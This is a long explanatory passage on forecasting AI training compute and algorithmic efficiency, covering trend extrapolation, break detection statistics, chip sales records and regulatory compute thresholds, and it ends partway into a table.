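# Forecasting growth trends that may bend: logistic fits, saturation models and weighted scenarios for AI compute and algorithmic efficiency

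## Why does a dated forecast depend on a break nobody has seen?

Trend extrapolation forecasts when a quantity will reach a given level by assuming that its past growth rate will continue. It is common in demography, energy planning and the study of technology. It is appealing in artificial intelligence (AI) because some of the main inputs have grown exponentially for years, that is, by a roughly constant factor each year. But the forecast date is right only if the growth rate holds until then, and a record of steady growth may contain no sign of when the rate will change.

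Training compute, one of the two series that matter most here, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's GPT-1 took about 1.8×10^19 operations in 2018, and its GPT-4 took about 2.1×10^25 in 2023, more than a million times as many, according to *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, a New York Times article in Italian translation (Bhatia, 2026).

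Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a test score that once took 10^25 FLOP now takes 5×10^24, efficiency has doubled. Efficiency is harder to observe than training compute, because someone has to find models from different dates with the same performance and compare how much compute they needed. Changes in efficiency also make training compute harder to estimate. When Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI, infers an undisclosed model's training compute from its test scores, it compares the model only with fairly efficient ones, because older, less efficient models would make the estimate too high.

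### Growth on a logarithmic plot

Forecasters usually plot such series on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from 10^24 to 10^25 is as tall as the step from 10^25 to 10^26. Each step is one order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. Constant exponential growth appears as a straight line, with a slope in OOM per year. Two other common ways to express the slope are the yearly growth factor and the doubling time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives all three for frontier language models since 2020: 5 times a year, 0.7 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The doubling time in months is 3.6 (twelve months times log₁₀ 2) divided by the slope in OOM per year.

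A breakpoint, or break, is the date when a lasting rise or fall in the growth rate begins. On the logarithmic plot, it is a kink between two straight stretches. Single models often fall below the trend line without marking a break. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more than GPT-4.5, and according to current estimates it did.

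Growth may also fade gradually as the curve approaches a ceiling that it never exceeds. The standard example is the logistic curve, an S-shape that starts out as exponential growth. It stops accelerating at its inflection point, when it reaches half the ceiling. With a ceiling of 10^29 FLOP, the inflection point would be at 5×10^28 FLOP, leaving room for at most one more doubling.

### From a level and a growth rate to a date

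Suppose a series stands at level C₀ on date t₀ and grows by g orders of magnitude a year. It reaches a threshold X on the date

t* = t₀ + log₁₀(X / C₀) / g

The numerator is the distance still to cover, in orders of magnitude (OOM), and the denominator is the speed. The formula also works for algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubled every year, a thousandfold improvement would take about ten years, because ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

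Suppose we want to forecast when someone will train a model with 10^29 FLOP. We can start from Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 5.0×10^26 FLOP and took 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, based on known details about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up from it.

The threshold is 200 times higher, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. At growth of 5 times a year, reaching it would take 3.3 years, until October 2028. At Grok 4's rate of work per chip, 10^29 FLOP would take about 5.6 million H100s a full year, while the largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

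Bhatia puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a larger run than Grok 4, at almost 10^27 operations, but cautions that such figures are estimates because the big companies do not disclose how they train. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that OpenAI began rolling the model out at the start of September 2026. If the frontier had grown by a factor of 5 each year from Grok 4, it would have reached about 3.2×10^27 FLOP by then, about three times Astra's estimated compute.

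This could be an early sign of a slowdown, but the evidence is weak. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses a guess that Anthropic's Mythos model, also from 2026, took about 10^27 FLOP, and describes that as roughly what Epoch AI's long-run trend implies. If that is right, Grok 4 was ahead of the trend in 2025 and growth has not slowed since. Still, counting from Astra instead of Grok 4, at the same 5 times a year, moves the forecast date from October 2028 to July 2029. Grok 4 gives rounder numbers to work with, but its dates are too early if Astra is the better guide to the frontier.

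An error of a factor of two in the level shifts the forecast date by one doubling time. Epoch AI found that its estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error shifts the date by about six months if compute grows fivefold each year, and by almost two years if it doubles every 20 months.

### Three futures with one past

So far the growth rate has stayed fixed. Suppose instead that it falls in July 2027, exactly two years after Grok 4. With a break at date b, from a rate g₁ to a rate g₂, the formula becomes

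t* = b + [log₁₀(X / C₀) − g₁(b − t₀)] / g₂

The term in brackets is the distance that remains at the break. Two slower growth rates are worth trying, and each is close to a recent trend. The first is 2.5 times a year, which is how fast the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly 6 times a year in 2023. The second is a doubling every 20 months, or about 1.5 times a year. A developer would get about that much growth with a fixed hardware budget and training runs of constant length, since chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023.

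| Path | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | Reaches 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year throughout | 2.5×10^27 | 1.25×10^28 | 6.3×10^28 | 3.1×10^29 | October 2028 |
| 2.5 times a year from mid-2027 | 2.5×10^27 | 1.25×10^28 | 3.1×10^28 | 7.8×10^28 | October 2029 |
| 20-month doubling from mid-2027 | 2.5×10^27 | 1.25×10^28 | 1.9×10^28 | 2.9×10^28 | July 2032 |

On all three paths, compute reaches 1.25×10^28 FLOP by mid-2027, one-eighth of the threshold. The remaining three doublings take 15 months at the old pace, 27 months if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and 60 months at the slowest rate. The paths are identical until the break, so a forecaster with perfect measurements up to June 2027 could not tell which one the world was on.

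The date of the break also matters, and it matters more when the slowdown is sharper. If growth slows to 2.5 times a year, the threshold arrives about three weeks earlier for each month the break is delayed. If growth slows to one doubling every 20 months, the threshold arrives almost three months earlier for each month of delay.

### Why more data helps with one uncertainty and not the other

One of the two sources of uncertainty in a forecast date is the present growth rate. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year for frontier language models. Starting from Grok 4 and assuming no break, the formula gives May 2029 for the lower rate and June 2028 for the higher one. This range of growth rates therefore shifts the date by about ten months, while the quickest and slowest paths in the table are nearly four years apart.

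More data shrinks that ten-month range. When a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute, the standard error of the slope is σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)², where σ is the typical scatter of models around the line, tᵢ are their release dates and t̄ is the average date. Each additional model adds to the sum, and models far from the average date add most. If models are released at a steady pace and their deviations from the line are independent, doubling the length of the record cuts the standard error to about a third.

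That calculation assumes a single line. A model that allows for a break has two more unknowns, the date b and the later growth rate g₂. If every observation comes from before b, the probability of the data does not depend on g₂, and it depends on b only through the fact that the break has not happened yet. A break at any date after the last observation, to any new rate, therefore fits the record equally well. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the available data cannot determine the parameters, even in principle. A forecaster who assumes a fixed one-in-ten chance of a break each year will still give the next year a one-in-ten chance after another year of unbroken growth. Meanwhile, the estimate of the current slope has become very precise, and the narrow interval around the forecast date can look like confidence about the future.

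Earlier data can still help. A gradual slowdown may slightly bend the trend before it becomes obvious, and there may be separate evidence about what is causing the growth. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer training runs, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. That is a reason to expect slower growth unless developers expand their hardware even faster, and it can't be found in the compute totals alone. Epoch AI recommends 4 to 5 times a year as a baseline for future growth, but it is difficult to choose how much to adjust that figure for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

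### Who needs the dates

Regulators are the clearest case. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", and how long any fixed threshold stays useful depends on how fast compute grows. If a threshold is set at ten times the largest current run, the largest runs will reach it in 17 months if compute grows 5 times a year, in two and a half years if it grows 2.5 times a year, and in five and a half years if it doubles every 20 months. Rising algorithmic efficiency also makes the threshold less effective, because a model of a given ability needs less compute each year and may fall below it.

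Legislators also need to know how many models a rule will cover. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The first model in its dataset to pass that level was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. If past trends continued, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. In the report's conservative scenario, companies finish the computing clusters already under construction and investment then levels off, which leaves 61 models by 2030. The aggressive scenario has 528. Much of that gap comes from assumptions about investment after the data end. Epoch AI concluded that policymakers who use a compute-based rule must either prepare for a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

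Companies that build AI data centres face the same problem when they decide what to spend. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that wants one for a training run in late 2028 has to commit in 2026, before a break in 2027 could appear in the data.

### Three ways of allowing for a break

One response is to fit a logistic curve to the series and estimate the ceiling and the inflection point from the fit. This approach depends the most on the data, because the early part of a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth.

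In a saturation-aware model, the forecaster supplies the limit, or a growth rate that declines over time, as an assumption. The forecaster might derive it from power supply, budgets or the longest practical training run, and the forecast is only as reliable as that derivation.

In scenario weighting, the forecaster considers several possible futures, such as the three paths in the table, and gives each a probability. Weighting their forecasts by these probabilities gives a spread of dates. It also puts the guess about the break into numbers that others can dispute.

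## What do the records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency show?

All three methods start from a record of past growth, and the record for training compute is much better than the one for algorithmic efficiency. Researchers can estimate training compute for each model separately, but they have to infer efficiency by comparing models, which leaves a far wider margin of error.

### Estimating the compute behind one model

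In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues assembled figures for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. By November 2026, the dataset had grown to over 3,700 models, according to Epoch AI's page *AI scaling*.

Epoch AI's summary *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) describes two ways to estimate a model's training compute, one of which is to count the arithmetic operations from the model's design and the length of its training. For language models, a common shortcut is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6×10^24 FLOP.

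The other way is to work from the hardware and multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of top speed that the chips reach in practice. Developers often left out some of these details even then. The 2022 team frequently assumed a utilisation of 10%, and when a paper did not name the chip, they guessed it from the year of publication. If the true utilisation was 30%, the actual compute was three times the estimate. An error of that size matters little for a trend that spans many orders of magnitude, unless the errors drift in one direction over time.

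Both methods cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it. The team counted a system as a milestone if it had major historical influence, clearly improved on the state of the art or had over 1,000 citations. Papers from the last year or two had not had time to collect citations, so the team relied more on its own judgement for them. The record is therefore least settled in its most recent years, where any recent break in the trend would appear.

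### Two clear eras and a doubtful third

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that training compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, with a range of 17 to 29 months based on only 19 systems. That rate roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2022, the doubling time was 5.7 months, with a range of 4.3 to 9.0.

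This is the largest break in the record, and growth sped up after it. A forecaster who extended the old trend from 2010 would have expected compute to grow about a hundredfold by 2022. At the new rate, it grew about 40 million-fold. The break is hard to date even in hindsight, because the growth rate changed without a sudden jump in the level of compute. Starting the new era in 2012 instead of 2010 changes the doubling time by only about 0.1 months.

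The paper also proposes a "Large-Scale Era" that began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. Large companies started to train models with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as typical systems of the same year. Compute for these large models then doubled about every 10 months, more slowly than for other models.

The evidence for this third era is thin. It rests on 16 models, which the team picked by intuition and then justified with a statistical threshold. They found much the same trend with other thresholds, but they had little confidence in the division between large-scale and regular-scale models, and they thought the slower growth might be noise. When they looked only at record-setting models, they found compute grew equally fast before and after September 2015.

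### How the choice of models changes the slope

Before the 2022 paper, published estimates of the growth rate differed widely. In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months, based on 15 systems from 2012 to 2018. In 2021 Lyzhov added seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had taken only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017.

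Sevilla and colleagues attribute the conflict to small samples and the assumption of a single trend. A trend line that runs from the ordinary models of 2012 to the very large models of 2017 is too steep, and a line that starts at one of those large models is too flat.

The table shows how much this affects a forecast. It applies each published slope to the previous section's example of a 10^29 FLOP run, counting from Grok 4 in July 2025.

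| Models and period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Reaches 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 prominent systems, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times | September 2027 |
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 times | October 2028 |
| All notable models since 2010 | 5.6 months | 4.4 times | February 2029 |
| Large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times | October 2031 |
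| Largest models, 2018–2020 | over 24 months | at most 1.4 times | after October 2040 |

The extreme rows come from small samples, and later data did not confirm them. The stall of 2018 to 2020 was not the start of a lasting slowdown. Epoch AI finds that training compute among the five largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

The better-supported estimates of growth in training compute range from 4 to about 5 times a year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4 times a year for all notable models, as of September 2025. In 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4 to 5 times a year for each of notable models, frontier models, the top language models and the top models within leading companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives about 5 times a year for the most compute-intensive models.

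The cut-off used to define the frontier also makes little difference. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the slopes for the top 5, top 10 and top 15 models. The results were much the same whether the series started in 2017, 2018 or 2019.

The right sample still depends on the question. The largest runs are most useful for forecasting when someone will first cross a threshold, while all notable models matter for forecasting how many models a rule will cover. Record holders alone are a poor early warning of a slowdown because the series gains a point only when a model beats the record. A year without a new record could be a break in the trend or just a gap between releases.

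### Little disclosure at the frontier since early 2025

Developers now disclose very little about training compute. Epoch AI can count a model only if its developer has announced it and enough information is available to estimate its compute. Even for Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, the estimate is extrapolated from Grok 3, which was released in February 2025. GPT-6 Astra and Mythos probably used more compute than Grok 4, but the only public estimates for them are the rough outside ones mentioned earlier.

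Errors in the newest data points distort the latest growth rate much more than the long-run slope. Suppose the estimates for the newest models are all too low by a factor of 2.2, the typical error when Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. A line drawn from accurate figures in 2020 to these estimates in 2026 would show growth of 4.4 times a year instead of 5. Over the last year alone, fivefold growth would look like growth of 2.3 times, which a forecaster could easily mistake for a break in the trend.

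A change in how developers use compute can also look like a slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, training compute fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text) and applied it to a smaller model.

### Chip sales since 2022

Chip sales provide a second record of compute, which does not depend on what AI developers disclose about their models. Epoch AI estimates these sales from company revenue, other financial disclosures and analyst reports. It expresses sales of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. The series measures new computing power sold each quarter, not the total stock or how much of that stock any company uses for training.

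Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), found that growth in new capacity slowed from roughly 6 times a year in 2023 to 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to the demand that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Nvidia met that demand with its new H100 chip.

An earlier analysis of the same kind of data had missed the change. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales since 2022 and got growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The break was already in the data. Adding up the estimates for individual chips gives these totals:

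| Quarter | Computing power sold (H100-equivalents) | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 91,000 | |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 534,000 | 5.9 times |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 1.36 million | |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 3.89 million | 2.9 times |

A straight line has one slope, so the fit averaged growth over these periods. It also included most of 2022, when sales were nearly flat. Nvidia's rose from about 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter to 77,000 in the fourth. This slow start offset part of the surge, so the average rate looked plausible for the whole period.

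The confidence interval did not show that the growth rate had changed. Its formula assumes that a single line describes every quarter, so it measures only how precisely the data determine the average slope. Both the sixfold growth of 2023 and the later rate of 2.5 lie outside the interval. A plot of the data against the line would have been more useful. Sales are below the line in early 2023 and above it in early 2024, and when neighbouring points stay on the same side like this, a single slope probably doesn't describe the data well.

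A change in coverage made the fit even less reliable. The data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start only in 2024. These companies made up a quarter of the computing power in the sales figures for the first quarter of 2024, so part of the jump in that quarter came from counting more companies. Epoch AI had expected the change to have little effect on the growth rate, because the three companies accounted for less than 10% of total chip production as of early 2024. The two yearly comparisons in the table are unaffected because each covers the same companies at its start and end.

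Quarterly sales growing by a factor of 3.3 a year would increase tenfold in 23 months, compared with 30 months at a factor of 2.5.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun to ship its new Rubin chips, but its accounts for the quarter ending in July 2026 included no Rubin sales.

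A single quarter can also make growth look faster than it is. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the TPUs (Google's own AI chips) that the chip company Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. But that is only about 2.5 times the earlier estimate for Google's chips in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI also calculated that newly installed compute in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024, which supports the slower pace.

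A slowdown in chip sales would not necessarily slow the largest training runs right away. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Their compute can therefore grow faster than the world total if they take a larger share. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI did this in 2024 and 2025, when its compute grew about fourfold each year.

Training compute had outpaced hardware before. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year, half the growth factor for frontier training compute. The number of chips they used and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6 times a year. Training compute grew faster partly because training runs got longer.

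### Inferring algorithmic efficiency

Developers rarely train an old design at modern scale, so researchers must estimate how much compute it would need to match a newer one.

The most direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to train old and new models to the same level of performance and compare how much compute they need. Hernandez and Brown did this at OpenAI in 2020 with image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. They re-implemented popular open-source models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The required compute therefore halved about every 16 months.

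The rate of efficiency improvement depends on the task. Hernandez and Brown also found that a 2017 transformer, the design behind modern language models, matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute. The compute required for this task therefore halved about every six months.

Ho and colleagues inferred the rate for language models statistically. They collected over 400 models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use about 231 of them. Their measure of performance was how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They then fitted an equation of this form:

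L = (A / N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters, D the size of its training dataset, Y its year of publication and Y₀ the reference year. A, B, α and β describe how the error falls as models and datasets grow. a and b describe algorithmic progress, meaning how much lower the error is for a later model with the same N and D.

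The time it takes for progress to have the same effect as doubling the number of parameters is T_N = (α / a) · ln 2. For data it is T_D = (β / b) · ln 2. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add up:

1 / T_C = 1 / T_N + 1 / T_D

T_C is the time efficiency takes to double. If progress had the same effect as doubling both parameters and data every 17 months, efficiency would double every 8.5 months.

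The team's best estimate was a doubling time of 8.4 months, or growth of about 2.7 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They tried around 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Uncertainty about the growth rate matters much more for algorithmic efficiency than for compute. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would take 7 years at the central estimate, but anywhere from under 4 to almost 12 years across the narrower of the two intervals. The interval for the growth of frontier training compute moved the date for 10^29 FLOP by only about ten months. Forecasters of algorithmic efficiency are therefore unsure how fast it is growing now, as well as whether the trend will break.

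One reason is that developers improved their algorithms and used more compute at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The team also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data.

Because a and b are constant, the equation also assumes exponential progress and cannot show a gradual slowdown. Ho and colleagues compared progress before and after several cut-off years and found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but they had too little data to rule out a smaller change.

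Extending the fitted trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of about 22,000 times. The team did not observe a gain that large in its data and advised caution about extrapolating over so many years.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on the smooth curve. It used experiments to measure the gains from individual innovations. At compute levels typical of 2023, the switch from the LSTM, an older design for processing text, to the transformer accounted for 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. The paper describes long periods of small refinements separated by rare changes of architecture. It also found much smaller gains at small scales, so there may be no single growth rate to extrapolate.

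If progress comes in jumps, the average rate predicts the next few years poorly. A period with one large innovation looks like fast exponential growth, and the slower years that follow look like a break in the trend. Ho and colleagues had estimated a smaller role for the transformer, equivalent to about 7 times more compute, or roughly a fifth of the gains over nine years. Their interval was wide, from 3 to 46 times.

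*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests into a single capability score for each model, then compares the scores with training compute and release dates. It models capability as k · log(C) + b, where C is the model's training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the model's algorithms. The paper estimates k from models that share a training recipe, so that the algorithms stay the same while compute varies. It then calculates b for every model and tracks how it rises. With compute held fixed, better algorithms would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on the paper's scale. Converting that gain into a compute saving requires dividing by k, so an error in k also affects the estimated efficiency growth.

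In a review of its work in 2025, Epoch AI wrote that better training techniques and data make models 3 times cheaper to develop each year. Development costs therefore halve about every seven and a half months, which is close to the central estimate from 2024. The agreement is reassuring but does little to narrow the uncertainty. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill and Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, argued in November 2025 that the data behind debates about software progress are shakier than most people realise, and called for more experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, still takes its figure for algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study.

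The older estimates also leave out the progress from reasoning models, because Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. Developers have released reasoning models since September 2024, training them to work through a problem step by step before answering. In an August 2025 analysis listed by Epoch AI, Ho and Arden Berg found that these models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

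This may have slightly affected overall capability. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If efficiency includes post-training, its growth may therefore have sped up in late 2024. But reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which could explain some of the faster gain.

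## How soon after a break can the data reveal it?

A single straight line hid the slowdown in chip sales after it had already happened. To catch such changes, a forecaster can fit a line that bends. If y is the logarithm of training compute (base 10) and t is the date, the model is

y = a + g₁t + δ · max(0, t − b) + error

In this piecewise-linear regression, the slope is g₁ before the break date b and g₁ + δ after it. If growth slows from 5 to 2.5 times a year, the slope falls from 0.7 to 0.4 OOM a year, so δ is −0.3. For any fixed b, ordinary least squares gives the other parameters. Some analysts fit two separate lines instead, which also allows a sudden jump in level at the break.

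### Testing for a break

The Chow test applies when the analyst knows the possible break date in advance. It compares the squared errors of a single line (SSR₀) with those of a model that includes the break (SSR₁):

F = [(SSR₀ − SSR₁) / k] / [SSR₁ / (N − m)]

Here k is the number of extra parameters, m is the total number of parameters in the model with the break, and N is the number of observations. Extra parameters always improve the fit a little, because they can follow the noise. Without a real break, F should be close to 1.

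The break date being tested has to come from outside the data, for example from the release of ChatGPT. Even then, Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* that a significant result may reflect a change at some other date.

If the date of the break is unknown, the analyst can calculate F for every candidate date and take the largest value, called sup-F. Random scatter will make even a steady series appear to bend somewhere, and taking the largest F selects the most convincing bend. Sup-F therefore has to exceed a higher threshold than an F for one date chosen in advance.

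Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tests for a break in a seven-parameter model of US GDP, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest Wald statistic, a close relative of F, was 27 across the candidate dates. For a date fixed in advance, anything above 18.5 would be significant at the 1% level. When the date is chosen by searching, the threshold rises to 26.7, so the result only just passed. Hansen also simulated series with no break, and about 11% of them had a largest Wald statistic at least as high. The published thresholds assume a large sample, and in small samples the test finds too many breaks.

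The same problem arises with AI data. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments. One measure was how much less computing time a model needed than a human expert to reach the same score. That advantage doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months afterwards, with a sup-F of 26.5. The other measure, the final score in the same test runs, had a sup-F of 7.2. If the break date had been fixed in advance, an F of 7.2 from a fit to 17 AI models would occur by chance about 1% of the time. After allowing for their search for the break date, Jaffe and Sherburn put the probability at 12% and kept a single trend for the final score.

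The date was uncertain even for the clear break. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their data 1,000 times, the break fell on the same model release in only 48% of the samples.

A series may also have several breaks. The standard approach, from the economists Bai and Perron, finds the break dates that minimise the squared errors and tests whether each additional break improves the fit enough to justify including it. Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each of up to five tests, which keeps the overall chance of a false break to about 5%.

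Adding breaks one by one can miss a temporary surge, because growth is the same before and after it, so a single break barely improves the fit. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, recommend testing first for any number of breaks up to a maximum. They also report that finding the dates one at a time, which works in many other models, fails for breaks in a linear trend. An analyst fitting a linear trend to the logarithm of compute should therefore estimate all the dates together.

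These searches usually exclude the first and last 15% of the observations, because a slope fitted to a handful of points is too unreliable. In a seven-year record with evenly spaced models, they therefore can't detect a break in the last year. Hansen points out that this is the critical period for forecasting.

### The shortest possible delay

The easiest case is when the forecaster knows both the old trend and the break date exactly. Subtracting the old trend from each new model's compute leaves a gap dᵢ of δtᵢ plus noise, where tᵢ is the time since the break. The least-squares estimate of δ is Σtᵢdᵢ / Σtᵢ², and its standard error is σ / √Σtᵢ², where σ is again the scatter around the trend.

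If developers release n models a year at a steady pace, then after T years Σtᵢ² is about n∫₀ᵀ t² dt, or nT³/3. Dividing the size of δ by its standard error gives the expected test statistic:

z = δ√(nT³/3) / σ

A value of 2 is roughly the usual 5% threshold. Suppose σ is 0.5 OOM (a factor of about three), growth slows by 0.3 OOM a year, and there are 10 models a year. The statistic then reaches 2 after about 1.5 years and 15 models. By then the new trend is 0.45 OOM below the old one, which is still less than the typical scatter of a single model.

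Doubling the number of models a year would shorten the delay only from 1.5 to 1.2 years, because the delay is proportional to (σ/δ)^(2/3) / n^(1/3), where σ is the scatter, δ is the change in growth rate and n is the number of models a year. A sharper slowdown, to one doubling every 20 months, would be detectable after about a year. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to monitor. If its growth halved from 2.7 times a year, and researchers could make only three comparisons a year with the same scatter, the delay would be almost three years.

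In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the old trend as well. With S years of earlier data at the same rate of releases, T in the formula becomes ST/(S + T). Searching for the break date also raises the threshold, perhaps from 2 to 3. When the expected statistic equals the threshold, noise will push the actual value below it about half the time. The table adds these complications one by one.

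| Situation | Delay |
|---|---|
| Old trend and break date known | 1.5 years |
| Old trend estimated from six years of data | 2.0 years |
| Threshold also raised to 3 for the date search | 2.9 years |
| An 80% chance of detection instead of 50% | 3.8 years |

Even these figures assume that models deviate from the trend independently of one another. If several models share the same chips or estimation error, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would. Deviations can also accumulate from one model to the next, as in a random walk, and the series may then drift from its old trend line for years even though the underlying growth rate has not changed.

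A forecaster can get an earlier warning by accepting more false alarms. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and his co-authors flagged an acceleration whenever the estimated slope after a break was sufficiently steeper than the slope before it. With moderate noise, they detected a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two to three months. But they also flagged an acceleration in 38% of the simulated series that had none. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Eight times as much noise made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, close to the factor of 4 in the formula above. The size of the acceleration mattered much less than the formula implies.

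### Did AI capabilities accelerate in 2024?

Applied to real test results, the same method put a break in April 2024. The rate of progress at the frontier rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on the paper's capability scale. This 1.95-fold increase was just short of the twofold increase the paper required for a detection.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics tests, an index based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, and the logarithm of the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

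For each measure, the analysts compared eight curves, including a straight line, a line with one possible break, and several curves that steepen gradually. They fitted each curve to the earlier data, predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is fairer than comparing how well the curves fit past data, which favors more flexible curves even if they predict badly.

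Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Because this split is by type of model, it does not give a break date, but the first reasoning models came out about five months after the break in the earlier analysis. Several of the gradually steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate.

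The conclusion stayed the same when the analysts prepared the data differently. They tried using only record-setting models, only the main releases from three leading companies, and daily values that reduced the effect of more frequent releases. They also checked whether dropping individual observations changed which curve ranked best.

WeirdML was the exception: a single straight line fit its data best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the fit could easily have missed a real break.

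Agreement between the other three measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may share a measurement artefact. Each combines easier and harder tests, and models moved from the easier tests to the harder ones around the time of the apparent break. If the harder tests separate models more sharply, steady progress will appear to speed up once those tests dominate the results. Many of the newer tests also cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. A general index that gives more weight to these tests will rise faster even if progress elsewhere has not changed.

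WeirdML's straight line is consistent with this explanation, since WeirdML is a single benchmark, but the lack of early data could explain it equally well. A better check would repeat the analysis with a fixed set of tests that can tell models apart both before and after the break. Until someone does that, the case for faster progress is strongest in mathematics and programming, and the exact size of the speed-up is doubtful. Training compute has a natural unit, so a change of tests cannot bend its trend.

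### How much old data to keep

After a suspected break, the forecaster has to decide how far back to go when choosing data to fit the new trend. In the earlier example, growth slowed from 0.7 to 0.4 OOM a year, and the forecaster has six years of data from before the break and 1.5 years from after it. The table shows the error in the estimate of the current slope when the forecaster fits one straight line to different periods.

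| Data used | Bias | Random error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
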